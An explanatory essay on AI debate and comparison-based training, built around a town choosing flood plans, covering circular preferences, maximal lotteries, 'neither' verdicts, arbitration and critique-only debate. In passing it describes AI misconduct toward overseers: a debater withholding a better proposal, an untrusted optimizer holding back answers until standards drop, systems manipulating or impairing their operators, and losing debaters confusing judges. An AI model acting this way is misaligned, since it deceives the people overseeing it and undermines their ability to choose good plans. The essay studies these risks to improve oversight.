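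The experiment changed the models' instructions but did not train them on the results, so it shows how they reacted to being told about a contest, not what they would learn from winning and losing. The threat of removal may also have affected them separately from the competition. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether any model knew of a better proposal and withheld it. To test that, researchers could privately give one debater two plans, one known to be better than the opening and one just good enough to win, and count how often it revealed the better one after training.

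## What "best" means when the judge's comparisons go in a circle

So far, every flood plan has had a score. A judge without scores may compare two plans on cost, speed and risk. Suppose the town has ruled out doing nothing and has four plans left. The numbers are again invented.

| Plan | Cost | Years to complete | Chance of a serious flood over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | $10 million | 6 | 10% |
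| Pumps | $20 million | 1 | 20% |
| Buyout | $40 million | 4 | 2% |
| Canal | $60 million | 10 | 30% |

The judge prefers whichever plan is better on at least two of cost, speed and safety. The levee beats the pumps because it is cheaper and safer, the pumps beat the buyout because they are cheaper and faster, and the buyout beats the levee because it is faster and safer. The judge has all the facts right and uses the same rule each time, but the preferences still go in a circle.

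The two-move test fails when the judge's comparisons go in a circle. Bob can answer the levee with the buyout, the buyout with the pumps, and the pumps with the levee, so all three lose as openings. The canal, which is worse than the others on every count, also loses. If Bob always finds a winning reply, Alice gets the same reward for a sensible plan as for the canal. Opening each new debate with the last one's winner doesn't help, because the town would go from the levee to the buyout to the pumps and back to the levee.

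A circle does no harm if some other plan beats everything in it, since Alice can open with that plan. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured two things when a language model compared responses to 100 prompts: how often its preferences contained a circle, and how often no response beat all the others. Both were common once the model had enough responses to compare. They became rarer but did not disappear when the model judged one checklist item at a time instead of the whole list. Some circles seem to come from combining several criteria into one verdict, and others from inconsistent judgement on a single criterion.

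### Comparing instead of rating

*Optimizing with comparisons*, an Arbital post from Paul Christiano's series on AI control, considers what training aims at when comparisons go in a circle. Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, starts with how hard it is to rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1. The right rating depends on what else the AI system could have done, and a rater often has no sense of how good an option is in isolation. It is also difficult to make ratings sensitive enough to reward small improvements while keeping them very consistent. It is much easier to say which of two actions is better.

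Christiano represents the judge by a function C(a, b) between −1 and 1, which is positive if a is better and negative if b is better. Swapping the actions reverses the sign, so C(a, b) = −C(b, a). He then uses C as the payoff in a zero-sum game where each player proposes an action. The player who proposed a receives C(a, b), and the other receives C(b, a). One AI system can play both sides, and neither side has to move second, unlike in his earlier scheme, where a critic replied with a counterproposal. The players only propose actions, so a separate debate could still be used to compare them.

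If every action has a value and C(a, b) is the difference between the values of a and b, both players should propose the most valuable action, which is "best" in the usual sense. If the comparisons go in a circle, any fixed proposal loses to some other action, so the players have to choose at random. Christiano replaces "best" with the game's minimax equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. He argues that training a system on comparisons with its own proposals leads to this equilibrium if the training converges. He thinks no other answer could be sensible when preferences come as comparisons, but adds that this one might not be sensible either.

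### A lottery over three plans

Suppose a twelve-member council judges the flood plans by majority vote. Three members care only about cost, five only about speed and four only about risk. Each member ranks the plans consistently, but the majority's comparisons go in a circle.

| Comparison | Votes | Members who must switch to make a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Levee beats pumps | 7 to 5 | 1 |
| Pumps beat buyout | 8 to 4 | 2 |
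| Buyout beats levee | 9 to 3 | 3 |

The last column can serve as the payoff. (Dividing it by six would fit Christiano's scale without changing the equilibrium.) Let l, p and b be the probabilities with which a player proposes the levee, the pumps and the buyout. The player's average payoff depends on what the opponent proposes:

- against the levee, −p + 3b
- against the pumps, l − 2b
- against the buyout, −3l + 2p

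Both players have the same options, so each breaks even on average in equilibrium, where no reply by the opponent can bring these payoffs below zero. This requires p = 3b and l = 2b. The probabilities add up to 1, so the levee has probability 1/3, the pumps 1/2 and the buyout 1/6.

Each plan's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The pumps are proposed most often because the buyout beats the levee by the largest margin. If a player proposed the pumps less often, the opponent could gain by proposing the buyout.

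The lottery gives the canal zero probability. All twelve members prefer every other plan to it, so six would have to switch to make a tie, and a player who proposed the canal against this lottery would lose 6 points each time. With a win-or-lose reward, all four plans lost as openings, but the lottery distinguishes the canal from the other three.

The levee is twice as likely to be drawn as the buyout, even though only three members rank the levee first and four rank the buyout first, so the probabilities are not shares of public support. If the judge reports only which plan wins each comparison, and not by how much, every margin within the circle becomes 1 and the lottery changes to give each of the three plans a probability of 1/3.

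### What the equilibrium guarantees

Christiano claims that the equilibrium uses only options that "can't be robustly improved upon". This means that for any option x that the equilibrium sometimes proposes, and any other option y, there is some plausible third option z against which x does better than y, so C(x, z) > C(y, z). For example, the levee beats the pumps, but the pumps do better than the levee against the buyout.

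This is because any y that did better than x against everything in the lottery would score higher than x on average. The player would gain by proposing y instead, so x would not be in the equilibrium. An exact copy of x is an exception, because it does just as well as x against everything.

Christiano's post mentions a further guarantee, that x does better than y on average against an option drawn from the equilibrium. "At least as well" would be more accurate, since the levee, pumps and buyout all average zero against the lottery. But he doesn't rely on this guarantee. He considers it "basically enough" for him to be happy with an AI system's behaviour that no alternative is reliably better, even if the comparisons record only which option won.

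This is much weaker than the claim that an action is the best one. The equilibrium can include the levee even though nine of the twelve council members prefer the buyout.

### The same lottery in voting theory and AI training

Social choice theorists, who study how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, had this solution long before AI researchers used it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, credit Kreweras with introducing it and Fishburn with developing it. They call it a maximal lottery, and other researchers call it the minimax winner or von Neumann winner. If one option beats every other, the lottery gives that option all the probability.

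Training a language model on human preferences usually means fitting a score to each response and rewarding high scores, but no set of scores can reproduce comparisons that go in a circle. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) dropped the scores in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their system makes several attempts at a task and is rewarded for each according to how many of the others it beats. They proved that one system playing against itself in this way approaches the minimax winner, and that it finds the best policy when consistent scores exist.

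In a test with three options and circular preferences, the system learned almost exactly the right probabilities, while a system trained on scores always ended up choosing a single option. But when the researchers randomly reversed some comparisons in simulated movement tasks, it did noticeably worse on some tasks than the system trained on scores, probably because fitting scores averages out some of the errors.

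Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that a family of newer training methods also approximates maximal lotteries. In one of their examples, three people out of five prefer blue to red. Adding green, which everyone ranks below red, can make red win under standard training. This happens because standard training favours the option that wins the most individual comparisons, and the two people who like red best rank green above blue. Blue still beats both other colours by majority, so the maximal lottery always chooses it, and a debater could not change that result by proposing green.

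A two-move game can also break a circle if the reward depends on the votes. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, study a leader who proposes first and a follower who sees the proposal and replies. In the council's case, every opening loses, but the leader can expect three votes out of twelve with the levee, four with the buyout and five with the pumps. The pumps are therefore the best opening, and the leader does not need to choose at random.

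The follower is also useful because it always replies with the option that beats the previous one, so three proposals show a person all three options in a circle. Three independent draws from an equal lottery have only a 70% chance of including a particular favourite. In an experiment with a small language model, a separate model that predicted human preferences scored the follower's reply higher than the leader's 60.5% of the time.

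Neither game deals fully with several criteria at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the opponent can choose both the rival plan and the criterion, the minimax theorem no longer applies and who moves first matters again. Such an opponent could make every option look bad by attacking the levee as slow, the pumps as risky and the buyout as expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise the opponent for straying far from an existing model. The trained system then compares well on every criterion with systems similar to it, which is a narrower guarantee than Christiano's.

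### When the town can build only once

A lottery makes more sense for a chatbot that answers thousands of people than for a town choosing one flood plan. Over many conversations, random choice stops the same group from losing every time. Halpern and colleagues describe a stronger result, which is that if people's comparisons follow a standard model of random error, maximal lotteries have very nearly the smallest worst-case loss of average satisfaction that any method can achieve from anonymous comparisons. But the town draws only once, and whichever plan it draws, most of the council will prefer a different one. If it draws the levee, the nine members who prefer the buyout can ask why they should accept the result.

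The council could instead treat the circle as a reason to reconsider how it is making the decision. Its members disagree about how much cost, speed and safety matter, and they could negotiate over that directly while considering all three plans together.

In the earlier example, by contrast, the circle came from a mistake. The plans had true values of 40, 55 and 80, and the judge's only error was to prefer the levee to the buyout. A win-or-lose lottery would give each plan a one-third chance, for an average value of about 58. Correcting the error would get the town 80, so further argument about that one comparison would help the town far more than a careful lottery.

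The equilibrium also covers only the options in the game. Suppose paying upstream farmers to let their fields flood would beat all four plans. Once a player proposed it, the lottery would assign it all the probability, but until then the lottery would give no sign that an option was missing. Halpern and colleagues define maximal lotteries for a finite set of candidates, but describe the set of possible responses as effectively unbounded. In practice, a system trains against opponents drawn from its own earlier versions, and an option that none of those versions produces has no effect on the result. The equilibrium therefore establishes only that no alternative the players can find is reliably better.

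Maximal lotteries don't change when someone adds an exact copy of an option, but a near copy can change them, however small the difference. If a second pump design does as well as the first against every other plan and narrowly beats the first, it takes all of the 1/2 probability assigned to pumps. This is harmless if the second design really is better, but if a trivial detail swayed the judge, the players learn to add that detail.

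The lottery also doesn't show whether any plan is acceptable. If every plan became worse by the same amount, the comparisons and the probabilities would stay the same. Christiano considers comparisons especially useful early in training, when all of a system's outputs are poor. They are useful then because they don't require any output to be good.

### Options that the judge cannot rank

The judge has an answer for every pair in a circle, but not for incomparable options, perhaps because nobody can say how much money a lower risk of flooding is worth. Treating incomparable options as tied, with C(a, b) = 0, can be misleading. Suppose the judge can't rank the pumps against the buyout, and still can't when offered a slightly cheaper version of the pumps that is clearly better than the original. If the original pumps and the buyout were equally good, the cheaper pumps would have to be better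 than the buyout, and the judge could rank them.

If these three are the only options and the judge records ties anyway, the equilibrium excludes the original pumps, since the cheaper version beats them. The probability can be split in any way between the cheaper pumps and the buyout, including putting all of it on either one. Both are maximal in Sen's sense, and the game gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

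When Alice argues that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, she is admitting ignorance. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. Otherwise, questions that are too hard might produce confident wrong answers that nobody could tell from right ones. The justification is required because a debater who could win just by claiming ignorance would do so on every question.

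The paper illustrates this with a board game that may be too long to finish. Alice claims that nobody can win within 100 moves, so the two debaters play, with Bob trying to win by then and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, he has refuted her claim, and otherwise she has justified it.

For the flood plans, Alice might propose the pumps first, planning to argue that nobody can rank them against the buyout. Bob can avoid that argument by proposing the cheaper pumps instead of the buyout, because the judge can easily rank them above hers.

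Judges have to decide how readily to accept claims of ignorance, and Irving and colleagues warn that developers can detect only some of the mistakes. Everyone will notice if debaters claim ignorance so often that debate becomes useless. It is much harder to notice when a debater confidently ranks two plans that nobody can rank and the opponent can't win by pointing this out.

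## What happens when both proposals are bad

Suppose the ground beside the river turns out to be soft. The levee is now worth 15 and the pumps 20, while doing nothing is still worth 30. Alice proposes the pumps, Bob proposes the levee, and the judge has to name a winner. The judge correctly picks the pumps, and the town ends up 10 points worse off than if it had done nothing.

### The best of a bad lot

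Philosophers of science have argued about a similar problem. Scientists often accept whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, a practice called inference to the best explanation. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the winner may be only the best of a bad lot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of.
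2. The comparison shows at most which of these is best.
3. The true hypothesis may not be among them.
4. Believing the winner therefore requires a further reason to think that the truth is probably in the set.
5. The comparison does not supply that reason.

The main reply, from Peter Lipton's *Is the Best Good Enough?* (1993), is that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably only if the background theories they use to rank them are mostly true. Since scientists reached those theories by the same kind of inference, anyone who trusts the ranking should also accept that scientists often think of true hypotheses.

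The five steps apply to plans almost unchanged, but the reply is weaker there. An engineer who can rank the levee and the pumps knows something about rivers, which should help in thinking of good plans. But seeing that the levee is worse than the pumps takes much less knowledge than thinking of the buyout.

A hypothesis that misses the truth is false, but a plan that isn't the best may still be well worth carrying out. A set of plans is bad when every plan in it is worse than the default, not merely when the best plan is missing. A scientist who doubts every hypothesis can decline to believe any of them, while a town that rejects every plan still has to live with the results of doing nothing. Van Fraassen accepted that circumstances can force people to act on the best option they have, but he denied that this gives them a reason to think the option is good.

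### Letting a debater defend the default

The simplest remedy is to let debaters propose the default. If Alice proposes the pumps, Bob can then propose doing nothing and win. The game stays zero-sum, and Alice learns not to open with a plan worth less than 30. With the noisy judge from the earlier examples, Bob wins 73% of the time against the pumps if he defends doing nothing, but only 38% if he defends the levee.

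Debaters still have a reason to look for better actions even when they can propose the default. If Alice opens with doing nothing, Bob needs to propose something better to win, such as the buyout. But this remedy works only if debaters choose what they defend. If researchers assign the levee to one debater and the pumps to the other, neither can argue for doing nothing.

The council could instead hold the debate as before and then make its own comparison between the winning proposal and the default. That would also save the town from the pumps if the council got the comparison right, but nobody would be rewarded for helping it do so.

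### Letting the judge reject both

A judge could also have a third verdict, "neither". Its effect depends on the reward each debater gets when the judge chooses it. In this table, Alice has proposed the pumps and Bob the levee, and the reward is normally 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Verdict | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pumps win | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither, which pays nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
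| Neither, which pays half | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Neither, which pays as much as a win | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both debaters score zero when the judge answers "neither", the game is no longer zero-sum, because their combined score falls by one point whenever the judge rejects both plans. Bob is losing anyway, so he gains nothing by showing that the pumps are worse than doing nothing. Before the debaters know who is ahead, each would lose half a point on average from a rejection, so both do better if the judge never considers the default. Giving each debater a full point for "neither" would be even worse, since both could then get the maximum score by proposing bad plans.

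Giving each debater half a point when the judge rejects both plans keeps the total at 1. Bob now gains half a point by persuading the judge that both plans are bad, and Alice has an equal reason to resist. But Bob has the same incentive when Alice's plan is excellent and his is not. He would also score twice as much by defending the default himself.

Rejecting both plans also makes it harder for bad debaters to improve, because a plan worth 20 then earns the same reward as a plan worth 2. A forced choice would still reward the pumps over the levee. Christiano thought comparisons especially useful early in training, when debaters are still bad. A developer could therefore use the forced choice to set the reward and ask separately whether anyone should carry out the winning plan.

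Websites that rank chatbots also have to decide what a shared verdict means. On Chatbot Arena, people write a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, explain that the site's rating method treats a draw as both a win and a loss, which narrows the gap between the two models' ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later votes more accurate, by a relative 1% to 3%. Draws were more common on very easy questions and hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. The study did not separate ties from "both are bad", so it doesn't show what rejections alone mean. Still, if "neither" mostly reflects how hard the question is, splitting the reward equally between the debaters has little to do with which of them argued better.

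### Holding each proposal to a standard

The judge could require the winning plan to be worth at least 30 as well as better than its rival. If only one plan meets that threshold, it wins. If neither does, the rules need another way to reward the debaters.

One possibility is to score the two plans separately. Each debater loses a point if its own plan fails and gains a point if the other's fails. The rewards always add up to zero, and each debater has a reason to attack the other's plan. In the example, both plans fail, so each debater ends with a score of zero.

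This scheme fails when both plans share a flaw. The soft ground undermines both the levee and the pumps. If Bob raises this against Alice's pumps, Alice can raise it against his levee, so neither gains by mentioning it. A debater who defends doing nothing can bring up the soft ground without hurting their own case, because doing nothing involves no building. This is a strong reason to have someone defend the default rather than rely on the two rivals alone to enforce a standard.

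A standard above the default creates a different problem, because it rules out some plans that would be an improvement. If the town insists on 60, it will turn down a plan worth 55, which is 25 points better than doing nothing.

Judges may also apply the same standard differently over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties. In about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

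Voters' choices between answers were much steadier. In 2024, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether people had raised their standards or were noticing more flaws. The log did not include the questions themselves, but the rise remained after they adjusted for the questions' language, subject and difficulty.

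They recommend asking for a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether each answer is acceptable. They also suggest keeping some unchanged models, so that a site can measure how much the voters have changed. When they corrected each model's results using votes on other unchanged pairs, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. A town could do the same by asking its judges to reassess a few old plans every year. Comparing each new plan with the default might be steadier than scoring it alone, though nobody seems to have tested this in debate.

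The share of rejections varies between sites. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which ran for four days at a conference and online, 129 of the 1,291 votes that counted (10%) were "both are bad". On Chatbot Arena, a forced choice would have hidden about one verdict in six. People use the option when they have it, but the votes were on chatbot answers, so they don't show how often two flood plans would both be bad.

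### Asking for more proposals

If the judge rejects both the levee and the pumps, the town gets the default, even though the buyout is worth 80. The judge could ask for another round, but if the debaters earn nothing until the judge accepts a plan, Alice can try the pumps first and hold the buyout in reserve. The ban on changing answers was meant to prevent this. As before, the judge should settle the first debate and then start a new one.

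A judge who keeps asking may also become less demanding. *How to safely use an optimizer*, a post on using an untrusted AI system, warns that such a system might withhold an acceptable answer until its overseers relax their requirements. If the town lowers its standard from 60 to 20 after three failed rounds, a debater that favours the pumps only has to wait for the lower standard.

How long to continue depends on how much harm waiting does and the chance of finding something better. Suppose another round delays the work by a month, which loses the town 2 points, and has a one-in-ten chance of producing the buyout. The expected gain is 0.1 × (80 − 30) = 5 points, so the round is worth holding. If the chance is one in fifty, the expected gain is only 1 point, and the town should stop. The judge seldom knows this chance, which depends on how well the debaters have already searched.

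### When rejecting a plan does harm

All these remedies work less well when the default is bad. Suppose an old dam upstream is failing, so doing nothing is worth 5. The pumps are now the best of the three options, and a judge who rejects both proposals out of caution chooses the worst one.

The default may also be unclear. "Keep the present policy" could mean clearing the drains every year, which is worth 30, or letting them clog, which is worth 10. If nobody specifies which, Bob can defeat the pumps by defending a drain-clearing programme the town can't afford. The council should write down the default before the debate and let both sides argue about its consequences. The default needs the same care when an AI agent asks for approval halfway through a job, because stopping it while it is moving a company's records between systems could leave both copies incomplete.

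Some judges will reject too many plans, perhaps because people blame them for a failed project but not for one that never started. Suppose a plan is worth either 55 or 20, and the default is worth 30. Wrongly rejecting the plan loses 25 points, and wrongly accepting it loses 10. If p is the chance that the plan is worth 55, accepting it is better on average when 25p > 10(1 − p), which means p is above about 29%. So the judge should sometimes accept a plan that is more likely to be bad than good. With a different default, or with a risk of disaster, the threshold could be far higher.

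When a deadline leaves no time for another round, asking for more proposals has the same effect as rejecting the current ones. If the town must sign a contract by Friday to have any protection before spring, a judge who asks for another round on Friday is choosing the default. The judge's standard for accepting a proposal should fall as the chances to find something better run out, just as the house seller's lowest acceptable price does. In the last round, the judge should choose from everything still available, including the default.

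### Rewarding a debater who admits ignorance

Irving and colleagues propose rewarding justified admissions of ignorance, which can help when the judge cannot tell whether the pumps are worse than doing nothing. This avoids the problem with rewarding both sides for "neither", because one debater still wins and the other loses.

A doubt is justified only if it matters to the answer. In Irving and colleagues' example games, a player who can prove the result by a short line of play defeats an opponent who pleads ignorance, even if other lines are too long to examine. Likewise, Alice may be right that nobody knows what electricity will cost in twenty years, but if the pumps are worse than doing nothing at any plausible price, they should still be rejected.

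The judge could also punish a misleading statement that the opponent has exposed, even if the debate then ends without answering the original question. The winner has earned a reward for honesty, but the town shouldn't treat the verdict as approval of the winner's plan.

A stricter approach is to leave most doubtful questions open. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described a design in which two AI debaters defend opposite answers and a human judge reports a level of confidence. If the judge reports 75% for one answer, its defender receives a small reward and the opponent a small penalty. The judge should move far from 50% only after seeing a fully satisfactory argument. Even if one debater was clearer and answered every objection, the judge should still report 50% if that debater's case is incomplete. Bowman accepts that many debates will not be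 settled, as long as the settled ones are right.

Someone in the audience asked what happens if both systems are confidently wrong because both lack the right theory. Bowman replied that the human has to check the evidence and logic instead of relying on the opponent to raise every objection. He expected a successful case to be close to a proof, which could make debates very long and expensive. Even with careful checking, judges in a study he described with human debaters confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

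This design accounts for the judge's doubt, but by itself it doesn't prevent the choice of a bad plan when both are bad. Suppose the question is "levee or pumps?" and both are worse than building nothing. A judge with complete proof that the pumps are better than the levee should still report nearly 100%, and the town will install them. The question has to be whether to install the pumps or keep the default. The design also gives a losing debater a reason to confuse the judge, since 50% is better for it than a clear defeat. Failing to settle a question does little harm when it is about a story, but if it is about flood defences, the town is left with whatever the default brings.

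### Whether AI models notice that every option is wrong

An AI judge might not use a "neither" verdict even when that verdict is available. The nearest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions that list no correct answer. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition questions with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. They counted how often a model pointed out that neither answer was right or gave the correct sum anyway.

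| Model | Warned that the answer may be missing | No hint | Told to pick one regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% |

All four models got at least 94% of the sums right when the correct answer was on the list, so they were not simply bad at addition. Two other models went on choosing even when the options were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple". Llama averaged 80% on one set of sums across several wordings of the instruction, compared with 42.5% for the original wording. Letting models reason before answering also helped greatly. Some of the failures therefore came from obeying an instruction that left no room to object, as happens to a judge who must name a winner.

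High stakes did not reliably stop models from choosing a bad option. In 50 scenarios where every option was unsafe or plainly wrong, GPT-4o refused 98% of the time when warned and 68% when told to choose regardless. In one question about how to use household bleach, the only options were leaving the container open indoors and mixing the bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o mini chose the open container, which is probably less dangerous but still bad advice.

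Góral and colleagues also gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three trick questions with no right answer. Participants spotted 2.02 of the three trick questions on average, and 14 spotted none, so at least 29 of the other 36 must have spotted all three. These figures contradict the paper's claim that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, gave eleven models groups of five questions about a passage, with one shared list of possible answers. They removed two of the five correct answers from the list and told the models to write "none" where the answer was missing. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a listed answer for 17% of the unanswerable questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for 70% and Qwen3-8B for almost all of them. A model's accuracy on the other questions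 did not reliably predict how often it made this mistake. Gemini 3.6 Flash was about as accurate as Flash-Lite but chose a listed answer for only 28% of the unanswerable questions.

When each question had its own list of options that included "none of these", every model made this mistake less often, and the range fell to between 10% and 56%. But ten of the eleven models also rejected more questions that did have an answer. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrongful rejections rose from 14% to 27%. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better with it on.

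Wrong options are harder to reject when they are plausible. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists made up of random wrong options, but for only 7% to 37% of lists that used a legal dataset's own, more tempting wrong options. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found models redoing a calculation to make it match a listed number when the right choice was "something else". Debaters would present the judge with the most plausible plans they could find, so the legal dataset is probably the better guide to how a judge would do in a debate.

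*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 7,000 pairs of answers. When it compared two answers directly, it almost always chose one, even though the instructions allowed a tie. This was often useful, because scoring the answers separately had hidden real differences between them. But choosing one of two plans doesn't show that the judge would rate either as acceptable. Developers would need to test an AI judge on pairs of persuasive plans that are both worse than the default, and also on pairs that include a good plan, to see how often it rejects good plans.

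### When an arbitrator must take one side's offer

People have used a forced choice between two proposals for decades. In final-offer arbitration, an employer and a union each submit an offer, and the arbitrator must impose one of them unchanged. The economist Carl Stevens argued for it in *Is Compulsory Arbitration Compatible with Bargaining?* (1966). Each side gains by asking for too much if arbitrators tend to split the difference, but an extreme demand is likely to lose if they must pick one offer. The risk of losing should push the two sides to settle.

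The rule can still produce two bad offers. Suppose a fair pay rise is 4%, the employer offers 0% and the union asks for 10%. An arbitrator who must pick the nearer offer has to impose 0%, while one who could choose any figure could award 4%.

In theory, the offers do not meet in the middle. Let the employer offer x and the union ask for y, and suppose the arbitrator picks whichever is closer to a fair figure that neither side knows exactly. By asking for a little more, the union gains more if it wins but becomes less likely to win. The employer faces the same trade-off in reverse. Steven Brams and Samuel Merrill showed in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (1983) that, when these forces balance, the gap between the offers is

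y − x = 1/f(m),

where m is the middle of the range of possible fair figures and f(m) is how densely the probability is concentrated there. If the fair rise follows a bell curve around 4% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap is about 2.5 points, so the employer offers about 2.75% and the union asks for about 5.25%. The less certain they are about the arbitrator's view, the further apart they stay.

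A union that wins with 5.25% gets the extra money, but a debater earns the same reward whichever plan it wins with. If both debaters care only about winning, each does best by proposing what the judge is most likely to favour, so both should end up at 4%. This advantage disappears if a debater has its own aim, such as selling pumps, because it will then accept a lower chance of winning to propose a plan it prefers.

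Evidence from actual disputes supports part of the theory. Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom, in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (1984), studied pay disputes involving New Jersey police, where some arbitrators had to choose one side's final offer and others could set their own figure. The arbitrators seemed to apply similar standards under both systems. Unions won about two thirds of the final-offer cases. Ashenfelter and Bloom attributed this mainly to unions making more cautious offers, rather than to bias. A side's record of wins is therefore weak evidence of whether its proposals were good, since a side can win often by asking for less.

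Evidence is mixed on whether the rule encourages settlement. Major League Baseball has used it for players' salaries since the 1970s, and most cases settle before a hearing. But in a laboratory comparison by Ashenfelter, Janet Currie and colleagues (1992), bargainers failed to agree at least as often under final-offer arbitration as when the arbitrator could choose any figure.

Settlement is the main reason to accept the risk of a bad award in arbitration, but zero-sum debaters cannot settle, because any agreement that helps one of them hurts the other. A debate with a forced choice therefore carries the same risk without that benefit. Iowa reduced the risk for its public employees. For many years, its arbitrators could choose the employer's offer, the union's offer or the recommendation of a neutral fact-finder, which served as a good default.

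## Debates in which the opponent may only criticise

In the critique-only format, Alice proposes a plan, Bob may point out its flaws but may not offer a counterproposal, and the judge decides whether the plan stands. This fits Irving and colleagues' original definition of debate, which lets the debaters start from either a question or a proposed action. It also resembles an older arrangement that Christiano describes in *Human arguments and AI control*. Someone who knows little about a subject asks one expert for a recommendation, asks a second expert to argue against it, and rewards whichever expert is more persuasive.

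The judge needs a standard for deciding whether a plan stands. Below, a plan stands if it is better than the default of doing nothing. The flood plans have their original values again: 30 for doing nothing, 40 for the levee, 55 for the pumps and 80 for the buyout.

### The case for a critic without a plan

The judge has only one plan to understand, so the debaters can spend the whole debate examining it. Bob also needs less skill, because he doesn't have to propose an alternative. For example, a geologist who has never designed a flood defence can still warn that a levee would stand on soft ground.

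Christiano makes a similar point in *Challenges for safe AI from RL* about AI systems that might manipulate their overseers. A second system can warn that a weakness exists without working out how to exploit it. He was optimistic mainly because he had not come across an error that was harder to point out than to exploit. His claim is about manipulation and security holes, but it seems reasonable for many physical dangers too.

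Bob can also stop a harmful plan when he has no alternative. Suppose Alice proposes blowing up an old dam upstream, a plan worth 5. Bob may not know how the town should deal with its floods, but he can show that the water would destroy a village. If the rules required a counterproposal, he would have to come up with one before he could stop the plan.

Checking a plan for disaster can take much less work than judging how good it is. In *Handling errors with arguments*, Christiano considers a second AI system that reviews every decision a robot makes. He suggests that this system first make sure a proposal won't cause irreversible damage, then assess its quality in detail only some of the time. A critique-only debate suits the first check well, because a plan that destroys a village is unacceptable whether or not anyone has thought of the buyout.

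### Flaws that depend on the alternatives

Most flaws are less clear-cut. Suppose Alice proposes the levee, and Bob objects that it will cost $10 million, take six years to build and leave a 10% chance of a serious flood over the next 30 years. The judge accepts these objections, correctly concludes that the levee is still better than doing nothing, and approves it. The town ends up 40 points worse off than it would have been with the buyout, because nobody mentioned that option.

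Each of Bob's objections depends on what else the town could do. Spending $10 million is a drawback mainly because the money could pay for something else. A 10% chance of a serious flood is poor if another plan would reduce it to 2%, but good if every other plan would leave it at 30%. The judge has to compare the levee with something, and under these rules that can only be the default of doing nothing. In effect, this is a debate between two proposals in which Bob can defend only the default.

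A stricter judge could reject any plan with a serious flaw. That judge would reject the levee, but also the buyout, which costs $40 million and makes families leave their homes. The town would end up doing nothing, which is the worst of the four options.

A mediocre plan may have no flaw for the opponent to criticise. Suppose Alice proposes flood-warning signs by the river, a plan worth 31. The signs are cheap, quick to install and harmless. Bob can say that they would achieve very little, but they would achieve slightly more than doing nothing, and he isn't allowed to name anything that would achieve more.

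Training could then push Alice towards the signs. Suppose the judge makes some mistakes and lets the signs stand 99% of the time, the levee 90% and the buyout 70%. The buyout does worst because it is easy to describe the distress of families who have to move. If Alice's reward depends only on whether her plan stands, she will learn to propose the signs. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano worries about actions that are "ineffective but criticism-proof". His example is an action that impairs the operator's judgement or software as soon as anyone looks at it, but the signs are hard to criticise even without any manipulation.

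Christiano's own definition of a good action avoids this problem. *Human arguments and AI control* defines an action as good to the extent that he would judge it good after a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. *Steps towards safe AI from online learning* turns this into a procedure in which the overseer asks an AI system which alternative would have been better. The original action earns a high reward only if it seems better than that alternative or nearly as good.

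### Whether "a better plan exists" is a criticism

In the critique-only format, Bob can still object that a better plan than the levee exists. This objection is relevant and true, but if Bob only asserts it, the judge cannot tell whether it is true.

If the judge accepts the bare assertion, Bob can use it against every plan, including the buyout, and Alice can't check every other plan to prove him wrong. The judge might be right to believe Bob most of the time, because most plans are not the best. But Alice would lose whether she proposed the levee or the buyout, so she would learn nothing about which to propose. If the judge ignores the assertion, the judge accepts the levee.

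The obvious way for Bob to prove his point is to argue that the buyout is better, but that is a counterproposal. He could avoid naming the buyout and say that the town could move the houses for less than the floods will cost. That is also a counterproposal, because the judge would still have to compare the levee with moving the houses.

Apart from unusual cases like the lost password, then, Bob needs to be able to make a counterproposal to refute a best-action claim.

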